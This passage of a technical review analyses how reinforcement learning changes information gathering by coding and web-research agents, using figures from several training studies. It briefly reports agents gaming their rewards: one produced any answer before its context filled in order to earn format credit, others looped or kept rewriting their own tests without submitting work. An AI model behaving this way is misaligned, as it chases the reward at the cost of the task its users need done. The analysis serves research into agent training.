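Suppose an agent searches for "Turing doctorate university" and then for "Princeton founding year". If the first search's results contain "Princeton" and "year" but not "founding", they contain two of the second query's three words, so the rate is two thirds. The log didn't include the retrieved documents, so Ning and colleagues reran the queries on the same fixed collections. The average rate was 54.35% when they counted all earlier results and 48.54% when they counted only those from the latest search.

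These figures are consistent with agents using what they find, but they don't prove it. The word "year" could appear in almost any set of results, and a new word might come from the user's question, which the log doesn't contain. As a control, calculating the same rate with documents from an unrelated session would show how many words match by chance. The measure can also miss real use of evidence because it ignores paraphrases. The average rate for repetitions was only 20.92%, but exact repeats automatically lower this figure because the formula gives zero to any query with no new words.

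### What a training curve averages

Even with good labels, a curve can change because its average covers different attempts. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in two ways. One run used GRPO with eight independent attempts per task. The FC-SWE run also gave the agent a second attempt after each failed first attempt, with the failed code change and the test output in its prompt. Late in training, the curves for the two runs had these averages:

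| Average per attempt, training steps 61–70 | GRPO | FC-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a tool call | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| Tokens written by the model | 17,800 | 16,200 |
| Attempts that reached the token limit | 10.5% | 5.2% |

The average numbers of turns are close, but the GRPO average covers only first attempts, while the FC-SWE average also includes second attempts, which begin with more information. As the agent improves, fewer first attempts fail, so second attempts make up a smaller share of the FC-SWE average. Suppose first attempts always take 60 turns and second attempts 70. If half of 128 first attempts fail, the overall average is 63.3 turns. If only a quarter fail, it is 62.0. The curve falls by 1.3 turns although neither kind of attempt has become shorter, and the gap between the two training methods in the table is only 1.6. Plotting first and second attempts separately would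 remove this problem.

Liufu and colleagues also count invalid tool calls as turns. If an agent made 60 calls at both the start and end of training, but its invalid calls fell from six to one, the curve would stay flat even though the agent made five more working calls. Such a shift is plausible because both training methods penalised invalid calls. Even a curve that excluded invalid calls would measure overall activity rather than information gathering, because working calls include edits and tests.

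Truncation, or stopping an attempt at a limit, also affects the average. An agent cut off after 70 turns might have continued to 90, but the log records 70. Leaving out truncated attempts would remove many of the longest ones, so it is better to keep them and report how many there were. Liufu and colleagues report the share of attempts that reached the token limit, but this may not include attempts that stopped at the separate limit of 100 interactions. An agent that writes less per turn can also fit more turns under the same token limit, so its turn count may rise even if it is no more inclined to gather information.

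### Controls for comparing checkpoints

To attribute a change to training, an evaluator has to run the saved checkpoints under matched conditions instead of relying on the training curve.

| Control | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| Same tasks | Mistaking harder or vaguer tasks for a change in the agent |
| Same harness, tools and instructions | Mistaking a different way of reading or logging for a change in reading |
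| Same limits and reasoning setting | Mistaking more room to look for a greater tendency to look |
| Same sampling temperature | Mistaking more random choices for a learned habit |
| Several attempts per task and several training runs | Mistaking chance variation for an effect of training |
| A comparison trained only by supervised fine-tuning | Crediting reinforcement learning with an effect of extra practice on similar tasks |

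Comparing attempts at the same task can reverse a conclusion drawn across different tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed attempts were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%, partly because hard tasks lead to both long attempts and failures. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful attempts were longer on 63% of the tasks that only some agents solved. In one of their analyses, Du and colleagues kept the task mix constant by testing the model on the same 120 tasks each time.

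Differences between training logs and a later evaluation can come from the harness. Liufu and colleagues trained their agents in OpenHands but evaluated them in SWE-agent, so a difference in how much the agents read could come from the tools. Settings can also have large effects. Badertdinov and Golubev found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from medium to extra high increased its tool calls from 24.2 to 43.4 per attempt, without any training.

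Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Du and colleagues used 1.0 during training and 0.7 in evaluation. They don't report how the change affected the number of looks, so an evaluator can't correct for it. Evaluators should therefore use one temperature for every checkpoint.

Repeated attempts show how much an unchanged agent varies. Badertdinov and Golubev split repeated attempts by the same agent into two halves and compared them on six measures, including the number of actions and the share spent exploring. The halves appeared to differ on at least one measure in 30.5% of splits, but on three or more in only 0.8%. A shift in a single measure is therefore weak evidence that the agent has changed if the evaluator has tested several. To estimate the size of a change, the evaluator can average each checkpoint's attempts on each task, subtract the earlier checkpoint's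 average from the later checkpoint's, and resample the tasks many times to get a confidence interval.

To tell whether a reward reliably produces a habit, researchers need to repeat the training from the same starting checkpoint with different seeds. Repeated attempts by one trained model don't show whether a second training run would produce the same habits. Du and colleagues trained each main configuration once. Liufu and colleagues repeated their evaluations with three random seeds, but these changed only how the trained model sampled its answers.

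For the supervised-only comparison, the trainer fine-tunes a copy of the same starting checkpoint on successful trajectories from the same tasks, with a similar number of updates. If reading rises as much in this copy as in the reinforcement-trained model, imitating successful attempts is enough to explain the increase. If it rises only in the reinforcement-trained model, there is a much stronger case that reinforcement learning caused the increase. Neither Du and colleagues nor Liufu and colleagues include this comparison.

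## How information gathering changes when coding agents are trained

Du and colleagues' training runs provide the most detailed published record of such a change. In OpenHands, the number of files their agent examined before its first edit rose from 3.45 to 6.92. Over the same run, its attempts came to take 78% more turns, and it switched from shell commands to a dedicated tool for much of its reading. Both changes affect how to interpret the rise in files examined.

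### Three runs from one starting model

Du and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They trained it separately in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode on the same 2,699 tasks. Each training step used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so the model went through all the tasks three times in 126 steps. The reward depended only on whether the tests passed, with no penalty for reading, turns or tokens. The researchers hid each project's git history, which agents had previously used as a shortcut, so the counts below don't include reading of git history.

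| Harness | SWE-bench Verified before training | Best score during training | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | 43,500 → 90,900 |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 41,000 → 51,000 |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | Rose, but by less than in OpenHands |

The best scores probably overstate the gains a little. The OpenHands run included 26 evaluations, and the last gave 68.6%, so the peak score may be partly luck.

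The gains in OpenHands and Claude Code were nearly the same, at 6.4 and 5.8 percentage points, but the average response more than doubled in length in OpenHands and grew by only about a quarter in Claude Code. Much of the extra work in OpenHands may therefore have contributed little to success. The evidence for this is thin, because Du and colleagues trained only once in each harness, and a repeat could change both the gains and the lengths. Responses grew in all three runs, which is better evidence that this model tends to work for longer when trained on these tasks with this reward.

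The limits did little to slow this growth. Du and colleagues allowed 170,000 tokens per response, and the average response at the end of the OpenHands run used just over half of that. The training calculation included attempts that reached the turn or token limit but excluded those that ran out of clock time, so timing out did not lower the agent's reward.

### More reading or longer work

For the OpenHands run, Du and colleagues scanned 420 attempts from each end of training for particular behaviours. Average turns per attempt rose from 46.6 to 83.1. A longer attempt offers more chances for any given action to occur at least once, so the share of attempts containing that action can rise even if the agent is no more inclined to take it on any one turn. If the chance per turn stayed the same, the share at the end of training would be:

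expected share = 1 − (1 − starting share)^(83.1 / 46.6)

For example, 26.4% of the early attempts never reread a file after editing it. Raising 0.264 to the power of 1.78 gives 0.093, so about 91% of the later attempts should contain such a reread because of length alone.

| Behaviour | Start | End | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file it has edited | 73.6% | 98.1% | 90.7% |
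| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% | 11.6% |

On this estimate, longer attempts could account for about 17 points of the 24.5-point rise in rereading, and for all of the rise in the other two behaviours. The formula exaggerates the effect of length because it treats all attempts as alike, although on some tasks the agent would rarely reread anything, however long it worked. Even so, the table shows why an evaluator should report how often an action occurs per turn as well as whether it occurs at all.

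The number of distinct files the agent opened before its first edit rose from 3.45 to 6.92. If every part of an attempt had lengthened equally, it would have risen to about 6.15. Distinct files normally accumulate more slowly than turns, because an agent often returns to files it has already opened, so the agent probably did come to prepare more before editing. But this explains little of the extra length, since at one turn per file, the 3.5 extra files would account for only about a tenth of the 36.5 extra turns. The rest must come mostly from other work, such as repeated reading, testing and further edits.

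The agent also reasoned more between actions. On a fixed set of 120 validation tasks, the share of its writing outside tool calls rose from 22% to 39% in OpenHands and from 18% to 39% in Claude Code. Early in training this share was lowest on the hardest tasks, but by the end it was nearly the same at every level of difficulty. That looks more like a uniform habit than an adjustment to what each task requires. Du and colleagues don't break down the file counts by difficulty. Doing so would help show whether the agent had learned to look at more files when that helps or by default, since a default habit would add files on easy tasks too.

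Another weakness is that the 420 attempts at each end of training may cover different tasks. If they consist of complete groups of eight, they come from only about 53 tasks, and a few tasks in large projects could raise the average file count. The evidence that attempts got longer is stronger, because the increase also appears on the validation tasks, which stayed the same throughout. On those tasks, turns with a tool call rose from 69.9 to 106.7 per task in OpenHands and from 63.6 to 76.9 in Claude Code.

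### A switch between reading tools

An agent in OpenHands can inspect a file with a shell command such as `cat` or with a built-in view command. During training, file inspection through the shell fell from 20.1% to 9.7% of calls, while use of the view command rose from 14.5% to 24.6%. Their combined share barely changed, from 34.6% at the start to 34.3% at the end.

Du and colleagues also give a broader measure of file operations, which rose from 23.9% to 34.4% in OpenHands even though the total stayed flat. This is apparently because the broader measure covers only dedicated file tools and leaves out shell commands. For Claude Code, its values of 37.8% and 32.0% are identical to those reported for dedicated file tools.

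| Share of tool calls | OpenHands, start | OpenHands, end | Claude Code, start | Claude Code, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated file tools | 23.9% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| Shell inspection | 20.1% | 9.7% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Sum | 44.0% | 44.1% | 44.3% | 39.3% |

If this interpretation is right, view commands account for 14.5 of the 23.9 points for file operations in OpenHands at the start and 24.6 of the 34.4 at the end. The rest, presumably mostly edits, rose only from 9.4 to 9.8 points. Nearly all of the apparent rise in file operations therefore comes from the agent using the view command where it had previously used the shell.

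The agent inspected files more often as its attempts grew longer, though inspections remained about the same share of its actions. Assuming one call per turn, inspections rose from about 16 per attempt (34.6% of 46.6 turns) to about 29 (34.3% of 83.1 turns).

In Claude Code, the combined share fell by five percentage points. Applying those shares to the turn counts on the validation tasks gives about 28 file operations per task at the start of training and 30 at the end. These figures are rough, because the shares come from training attempts and include edits, but they suggest that the number of file operations did not fall even though their share did.

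The switch also casts some doubt on the doubling, because Du and colleagues don't specify which commands their scan counts as examining a file. By the estimate above, view commands alone rose from about 7 to 20 per attempt. If the scan missed files opened through the shell, the agent could appear to explore more only because it had changed tools. The measure of rereading after an edit would have the same fault in that case. Du and colleagues have released the trained models and their framework, so another evaluator could rerun both checkpoints and count every file whose contents the agent saw.

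### Fewer wrong files and more loops

The failed attempts give the best evidence on whether the added work was useful. Du and colleagues used fixed rules to sort the results of the first and last evaluations in the OpenHands run, which covered the same 500 tasks. The numbers below are task counts calculated from their percentages.

| Result | First evaluation | Last evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 319 | 343 |
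| Edited the right file but did not fix the problem | 131 | 109 |
| Edited the wrong file | 32 | 15 |
| Used up its budget in a repeated pattern | 8 | 27 |
| Made no edit | 8 | 4 |
| Failure of the environment or verifier | 2 | 2 |

Edits to the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0% of tasks, as one would expect if reading more before editing helped the agent find the fault. Over the same period, the share of tasks in which the agent repeated itself until the budget ran out rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. That was an increase of 19 tasks, slightly more than the decrease of 17 in tasks with wrong-file edits.

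Each evaluation ran every task once. If we treat the two evaluations as independent samples, a change as large as the one in wrong-file edits would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and a change as large as the increase in loops about 0.1% of the time. This suggests that the two checkpoints really differ, but a second training run from the same starting model might not produce the same differences.

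The table also doesn't show that reading caused the improvement, because the agent's reading, reasoning, testing and editing all changed together. An evaluator could isolate the effect of reading by limiting the final checkpoint to three or four files before its first edit. If it then edited the wrong file as often as the early checkpoint did, the extra reading would have been responsible for the improvement. It is also unclear whether the loops consist of rereading, since an agent can get stuck running the same failing test or making and undoing the same change. Du and colleagues regard the loop category as less reliable than the others because they infer a wasted budget from repetition alone.

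Training mainly made success more consistent. The share of training tasks the agent solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 83.2% to 87.9%, while the share it solved all eight times rose from 28.3% to 39.4%. Looking more carefully before editing could plausibly have this effect, since it would prevent occasional careless failures on tasks the agent could already solve. Recovery from mistakes improved much less. Among attempts in which a command failed, the share that still solved the task rose from 63.9% to 66.8%.

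### Longer attempts in two other projects

In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on three kinds of task. They used the same algorithm and settings for all three, with a reward of 1 or 0. For bug fixing, the agent had a single shell tool for searching, reading, editing and testing.

| Task | Success rate | Average response length in tokens |
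|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 0.11 → 0.43 | 13,000 → 33,000 |
| Answering hard questions from the web | 0.22 → 0.52 | Under 3,000 → 40,000 |
| Using shopping, banking and other applications | 0.48 → 0.55 | 1,000 → over 5,000 |

Luo and colleagues attribute the growth in response length on bug-fixing tasks over 60 training steps to more investigative turns before editing. They don't report the number of these turns, and longer reasoning or repeated test runs could have the same effect. The figures also come from a fluctuating training curve, on which the bug-fixing success rate came close to 0.6 before ending at about 0.43. In the application tasks, responses grew fivefold while the success rate rose by only 0.07, so response length is a poor guide to how much the added work helped.

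*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because it reports results for both a supervised checkpoint and the reinforcement-trained checkpoint made from it. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful attempts by two stronger models, then trained it with a reward for passing tests. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4% and its average number of turns from 93.6 to 111.2.

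Most of the growth was in running shell commands and replacing text in files, which Song and colleagues interpret as repeated debugging. This differs from reading more before starting. However, their tool counts group all shell commands together, including `grep` searches and test runs, so one can't tell how much of the increase was reading.

Song and colleagues' loss function is unlikely to have caused the growth, since it divides by a constant instead of each attempt's length and so avoids the bias towards long failures. Their limits are a likelier explanation. Supervised fine-tuning used only attempts of up to 100 turns, whereas reinforcement learning allowed 150. After every turn, the harness showed how many remained. A correct fix earned 1 if the agent submitted it and 0.5 if the harness had to submit it at a limit. An agent could therefore work for 140 turns without losing reward, as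 long as it submitted before the end. In evaluation, the trained model's attempts clustered between 120 and 140 turns.

When Song and colleagues varied the turn limit from 25 to 150, both checkpoints solved more tasks at higher limits, with little gain beyond 125. This shows that some of the added turns helped, but it doesn't separate the value of reading from that of testing and editing.

Early in reinforcement learning, the agents clearly wasted effort. About 20% of attempts reached a limit, often because the agent kept writing and changing its own tests without submitting anything. Song and colleagues checked the code these attempts left behind and found that 24.3% of it already solved the problem. Some caution was reasonable because the agents had no access to the hidden tests, but in these cases they lost the reward because they didn't stop. Before the harness began submitting the code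 for them, this pattern lowered the average reward until training collapsed.

### What developers have noticed in their products

Companies that train and sell coding agents have described similar changes. In AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, a talk recorded in November 2025, Lee Robinson of Cursor recalls that early checkpoints of the company's first Composer model made too many edits, some of them unnecessary. He says that with more training, the model searched and read more files and found the right place before editing.

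Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, trained a model with about a hundred times as much reinforcement-learning compute as it used for the model's predecessor, SWE-1.5 (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*). The new model scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. It also took more turns, especially on difficult requests, and in everyday use at the company it reasoned in loops and checked its own work too much.

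Baronio and colleagues list exploring the codebase and gathering context before writing code among their improvements over SWE-1.5. They present this change as a fix they set out to make, so it may reflect deliberate choices about data or rewards. It is therefore weak evidence that rewarding correct results is enough to produce this behaviour.

The same caution applies to Cursor, which trained the later Composer 2 with added rewards for coding style and communication, penalties for poor tool calls, and further behavioural rewards whenever an unwanted habit appeared, such as using only the terminal and ignoring the other tools. Baronio and colleagues saw a similar shift in SWE-1.6, which began to search with shell commands because these were more expressive and solved tasks faster. The OpenHands agent moved the opposite way, from the shell to the view command. Counting tool calls by name would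 therefore mislead in opposite directions for these two agents.

These accounts are valuable because they describe large models doing everyday work, which few outside researchers can observe during training. But none of them counts files or searches, or compares how much different checkpoints read on the same tasks. SWE-1.6 and SWE-1.5 come from the same pre-trained model, but Cognition changed the training method, the tasks and the compute between them. The users who judged the self-verification "excessive" were also waiting for an answer. To test that judgement, Cognition would have to measure how often the extra checks found a mistake and compare that benefit with the delay. Song and colleagues' check of unsubmitted code comes closer to such a test, because it identifies attempts in which the agent carried on after the work was complete or failed to recognise that it was.

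### Training that made attempts shorter

None of these projects reports that an agent came to read fewer files when it was rewarded only for passing tests. Attempts did get shorter in several other circumstances, but the published figures are mostly turn counts, which don't measure reading separately.

Song and colleagues found that imitation training shortened the agent's runs. As they increased the number of supervised examples from zero to 60,000, the average number of turns fell from about 115 to 94 and the score rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. The examples were all successful runs of at most 100 turns, so the model was copying relatively direct solutions.

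Song and colleagues later fine-tuned their reinforcement-trained checkpoint again on examples that used better navigation tools. These tools rely on the Language Server Protocol, the standard that lets code editors jump to a function's definition or list every place that uses it. An agent without them has to search for the function's name as text and read the results. After the fine-tuning, the average attempt took 91.7 turns, down from 111.2, and the agent processed 23.7% fewer input tokens. Its score barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.0%, a difference of two tasks out of 500.

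The tools themselves account for some of these gains. Two models without this fine-tuning, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, also solved slightly more tasks when they had the tools, but their attempts shortened by only 5.0 and 2.9 turns on average, compared with 19.5 for the fine-tuned model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the additional training also changed the model's behaviour. Its new average was close to the 93.6 turns of the original supervised checkpoint, so it may largely have returned to how it worked before reinforcement learning. Either way, the agent kept nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning after its turn count fell back, which suggests that much of the increase in turns was unnecessary once it had the new tools.

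A direct penalty can also shorten attempts. For Composer 2, Cursor combines an attempt's tool calls, turns and tokens into a weighted total, x, and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The settings k and q determine how sharply the curve bends. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, increasing x from 3 to 4 adds 0.47 to the penalty, but increasing it from 99 to 100 adds only 0.10. An extra look therefore adds most to the penalty on an easy task that needs few actions. Because x includes the tokens that tools return, opening a long file increases the penalty more than opening a short one.

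Cursor found that such penalties taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel. An agent that opens ten files at once takes one turn instead of ten but reads just as much, so a lower turn count does not prove that an agent has become more selective. The same problem applies to the final version of SWE-1.6, which Cognition's *Research* page dates to April 2026. Cerebras, the chip company that runs the model for Cognition, says that the model loops far less than before and makes far more parallel calls. Less looping would reduce repeated work, but more parallel calls might only fit the same work into fewer turns.

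Penalties can also suppress useful work if they start too early. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-detection model that Cognition trained with another company, Applied Compute. Cognition reports that training the model for both accuracy and speed from the start made it collapse into shallow behaviour. The developers instead trained it for accuracy first, then added a penalty for delay based on how long users waited before turning to something else. The value of information may explain the failure. An untrained agent makes poor use of what it reads, so a look might at first raise its chance of success by only 0.02. A penalty of 0.05 would discourage that look before the agent had learned to gain 0.20 from it.

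Information gathering can stop entirely when training breaks down. Du and colleagues describe an earlier run with a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which the average number of turns fell from 18.9 to about 1. The model had stopped calling tools and instead wrote shell commands as ordinary text, which the harness did not execute. Its success rate on held-out tasks dropped from 23.0% to 1.4%. On a chart of reading per attempt, the first few steps of this collapse could look like growing efficiency, so the chart should also show the success rate and the number of valid tool calls.

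## When training makes research agents search more or less

Coding agents mostly learned to work for longer when developers rewarded them for passing tests. Among research agents rewarded for correct answers, one nearly doubled its number of turns, while another cut its tool calls per correct answer by up to a seventh and became slightly more accurate. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent searches more or less. How much the agent searched before reinforcement learning, and whether its tools helped it then, seem to matter more.

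### Runs in which searching grew

One of the clearest increases was in an agent that barely searched before training. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that reads images and text, to answer questions about pictures. In one example, the agent sees a car and must name the city with a monument to the airman whose emblem the carmaker adopted. It has to recognise the car as a Ferrari, identify the airman as Francesco Baracca, and find that his monument is in Lugo. Another language model judged the answers to compute the reward, and the agent had at most six turns.

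| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 2.27 | 4.28 |
| Attempts with at least one web search | 72% | 99% |
| Attempts with at least one reverse image search | 55% | 79% |
| Average accuracy of the larger model on six benchmarks | 40.9% | 54.6% |

Before training, 62% of attempts ended after one or two turns. Afterwards, 32% reached the six-turn limit, so the new average number of turns probably understates how long the agent would have continued without the limit. But the share of attempts in which the agent extracted a web page's full text fell to 24%.

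The harness may account for part of the increase. It ends an attempt early if the agent asks to stop and states a confidence above 0.7, or if two tool calls in a row fail. An agent that learned to state lower confidence, or to make fewer failed calls, would take more turns without being more inclined to search. An evaluator could separate these causes by counting how often each rule ended an attempt.

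*MiroThinker* (2025), from the MiroMind team, describes an agent that searches far longer and can make up to 600 tool calls on one question. The harness keeps only the five latest tool results so that the calls fit in the context. On four benchmarks, the reinforcement-trained 30-billion-parameter model produced longer trajectories than its supervised version and scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher on average. Some of that difference may come from an intermediate stage in which the developers trained the model to prefer correct attempts over incorrect ones.

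MiroMind also filtered the attempts used for reinforcement learning. The developers discarded failed attempts that repeated an action in a loop or gave up too early, so those attempts didn't discourage either habit. They also discarded successful attempts with redundant retries, so training didn't reward the retries. They still found that some of the trained model's additional calls contributed little or nothing. The *SAAS* experiments had the same problem.

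In *Beyond Turn Limits*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called DeepMiner on questions that each required at least four web sources. They removed questions that a search engine or a reasoning model could answer directly. Each attempt was limited to 60 turns, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. During training, the agent's trajectories grew steadily longer and the average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.60. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web, rose from about 22% to 33.5%.

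Longer trajectories don't necessarily contain more searches. DeepMiner's harness replaces old tool results with a short placeholder, and Tang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the growth in length to text the model wrote itself. That text includes reasoning as well as queries, so a count of tool calls at each checkpoint would be better evidence of how much the model searches.

### Runs in which searching shrank

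In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a medical research agent from Tongyi DeepResearch, a model that other developers had already trained to search. They first fine-tuned it on the shortest correct trajectory for each question, excluding trajectories with repetitive queries. Reinforcement learning then reduced its tool calls further. The table compares the fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained checkpoints on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH.

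| Benchmark | Tool calls per correct answer | Questions finished within the limits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | 28.09 → 24.01 | 67.6% → 72.5% | 55.4% → 57.6% |
| BrowseComp | 40.03 → 37.12 | 58.0% → 63.5% | 45.5% → 47.0% |

The reward contained no penalty for searching. A correct answer earned 1, or 0.8 if its format was wrong, and an incorrect answer earned 0. But the fine-tuned agent ran out of tool calls or context on 32% of the Chinese questions and 42% of the English ones. If it ran out as often in training, each unnecessary search made a correct answer less likely, so the limits indirectly penalized searching.

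Averages over only correct answers can be misleading, because the two checkpoints may answer different questions correctly. A checkpoint that newly solves some easy questions will have a lower average even if it searches just as much on every question. In this case, response length also fell steadily during training, which suggests a broader change. Comparing tool calls on the questions both checkpoints solved would be a more direct test.

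A drop in searching can also be harmful. In an earlier version of their reward, Lin, Liang and colleagues gave the agent credit for correct formatting even when its answer was wrong. The agent learned to produce some answer before the context filled up, and its accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving.

Huawei's *SearchArt* (2026) reports that tool calls fell sharply early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off, while the reward kept rising. The reward included a term for the number of turns. With a limit of 100 turns, this term was highest between 20 and 70 and negative below 10 or above 80. We therefore can't tell from the drop how a reward for correct answers alone would change the number of tool calls.

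The finished agent still averaged more turns on BrowseComp than Qwen3.5-27B, the model Huawei started from (37.6 compared with 34.1). Supervised fine-tuning may have raised the number before reinforcement learning lowered it, since Huawei's synthetic search data contained trajectories of 20 to 149 turns. Measuring the fine-tuned checkpoint on BrowseComp would show whether this happened.

The increase over Qwen3.5-27B was uneven. Both models had a median of 20 turns, but the 90th percentile rose from 81 to 98.8. Huawei interprets this as greater persistence on difficult questions. However, its own analysis found that many training attempts that exceeded the context limit consisted of repetitive searches that found little. To tell persistence from repetition, an evaluator would need to know how many of the additional long attempts ended in correct answers.

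### How the baseline changes the answer

*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent that searched more or less after reinforcement learning, depending on which checkpoint it was compared with. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on long attempts, including some in which the agent gave a wrong answer, checked it and tried again.

| Stage | HotpotQA: tool calls | HotpotQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: tool calls | SimpleQA: accuracy |
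|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.57 | 62.9% | 3.76 | 65.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.43 | 68.8% | 10.82 | 76.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.91 | 70.9% | 8.61 | 78.9% |

On HotpotQA, the final agent made more than twice as many calls as the original model but 41% fewer than the fine-tuned checkpoint. The comparison with the checkpoint isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The agent also answered 11 more of the 512 questions correctly than the checkpoint did. That gain could easily be chance, but the agent clearly kept its accuracy while searching much less.

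After reinforcement learning, most HotpotQA attempts contained between five and eight calls, and very short and very long attempts became rare. The reward included a penalty for long outputs and a discount for each additional answer the agent submitted. The discount can't explain most of the drop in calls, because a version trained with only one submission per attempt averaged 7.38 calls. The length penalty may have contributed.

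He and colleagues suggest that the agent rarely made fewer than five calls because repeated tool use helped it verify answers. But their prompt told it not to use its own knowledge and to take every fact from the tools, so it may instead have been following the prompt or a fixed routine. Repeating the evaluation without that instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why an agent may abandon a tool

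*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows how training can discourage tool use, although it studies small models that solve mathematics problems with a code-running tool rather than web search. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered an average of 21.0% of questions correctly across six benchmarks, but only 5.5% when prompted to use the tool.

An attempt that skipped the tool was therefore more likely to earn a reward. When the researchers trained this model with an existing method called ReTool, it increasingly answered without running code, while its accuracy on the training problems rose. By contrast, before training, the larger Qwen3-VL model that Peng and colleagues used scored 14.2% without tools and 40.9% with them. In each case, training moved the agent towards the approach that already worked better.

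Failed tool calls can add to this effect. Models tend to try again after a call fails, so an attempt that goes wrong may contain many calls. Suppose an agent attempts a problem four times. Three attempts succeed after one call each, and the fourth makes five calls and gives a wrong answer. Each call is 50 tokens long and takes one turn, and each attempt ends with a separate turn for the answer.

| Attempts | Turns | Tokens in tool calls | Advantage per token | Total credit for tool calls |
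|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct, combined | 6 | 150 | +1 | +150 |
| One incorrect | 6 | 250 | −1 | −250 |

The advantages are equal and opposite because this version of GRPO averages reward over turns, and half of the turns belong to correct attempts. The total credit for tool calls is −100, so the update on balance discourages them, even though three of the four attempts used the tool successfully. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* proves that in any group with both correct and incorrect attempts, the total is negative exactly when the incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the correct ones.

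An agent can keep using its tool despite negative credit. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with this version of GRPO, its rate of tool use stayed roughly stable, but a shrinking share of its calls executed successfully. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools.

The researchers' method, TACA, offsets the negative credit and compares attempts with and without the tool on the same problem. It also trains the model to repeat tool calls from earlier successful attempts. Under TACA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept using the tool and averaged 33.2% accuracy, compared with 28.6% under ReTool. This suggests that the ReTool agent stopped using a tool it could have learned to use well. An early penalty can similarly discourage an agent from gathering information before it has learned how to benefit from it.

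### What decides the direction

The table compares the conditions of these runs. It shows the direction of change relative to the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, except for MiroThinker, which is compared with its supervised version.

| Agent | Starting point | Questions | Limit | Tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (*MTA-Agent*) | General model, 2.27 turns | Up to four linked facts about an image | 6 turns | Web and image search; two failures in a row end an attempt | More turns |
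| MiroThinker | Fine-tuned search agent | Facts linked across several documents | Up to 600 calls | Live web; developers filter out some attempts with repeated failures | Longer trajectories |
| DeepMiner | Fine-tuned on about 3,000 trajectories | At least four sources each | 60 turns | Web search and page reading | Longer trajectories |
| WebSeer | Fine-tuned, 13.43 calls on HotpotQA | Facts from several articles | 30 turns | Wikipedia only in training, for stability | Fewer calls |
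| QuarkMedSearch | Fine-tuned on the shortest correct trajectories | Medical and general, of moderate difficulty for the agent | 128 calls in evaluation | Live web and a medical search engine | Fewer calls per correct answer |
| SearchArt | Fine-tuned on attempts of 3 to 100 turns | Long searches across scattered sources | 100 turns | Live web with caching and backups | Fewer calls, then stable |
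| ReTool baseline | General model, worse with the tool than without it | Mathematics | 6 turns | Code; 79% of calls succeed | Less tool use |

The turn limit doesn't determine whether training makes an agent search more or less. Qwen3-VL and the ReTool baseline both had six turns, yet one came to use its tools more and the other less. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference either, since DeepMiner and QuarkMedSearch both trained on questions that required long searches. Difficulty probably affects how much searching is worthwhile, which would help explain why WebSeer settled at about eight calls on HotpotQA while QuarkMedSearch still made 37 per correct answer on BrowseComp.

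How much each agent searched before reinforcement learning fits the results better. Qwen3-VL often stopped after one or two turns, although its questions could require four linked facts, so more searches could help a lot. WebSeer was already making more than 13 calls on questions it could answer with eight. QuarkMedSearch often ran out of room for more searches. DeepMiner and MiroThinker are less informative because their published results don't include a comparable starting number of calls.

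The evidence on tool reliability is weaker. The ReTool baseline had a tool that often failed, but it was also a very small model working on a different kind of problem. Researchers could test reliability directly by training copies of one checkpoint with search tools that fail on 0%, 10% and 30% of calls. They could test the effect of the starting point in the same way, by first fine-tuning copies on short or long solutions to the same questions. The table can suggest explanations but can't establish them, because it has only seven runs and they differ in so many ways.

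### Whether more searching caused the higher scores

*MiroThinker* presents the rise in both interactions and accuracy as evidence that research ability improves with the number of interactions. But other behaviour can change at the same time, as in Du and colleagues' coding runs. The later checkpoint may write better queries, choose better pages or recognise a correct answer more reliably, and any of these could raise accuracy even if the additional calls contributed nothing.

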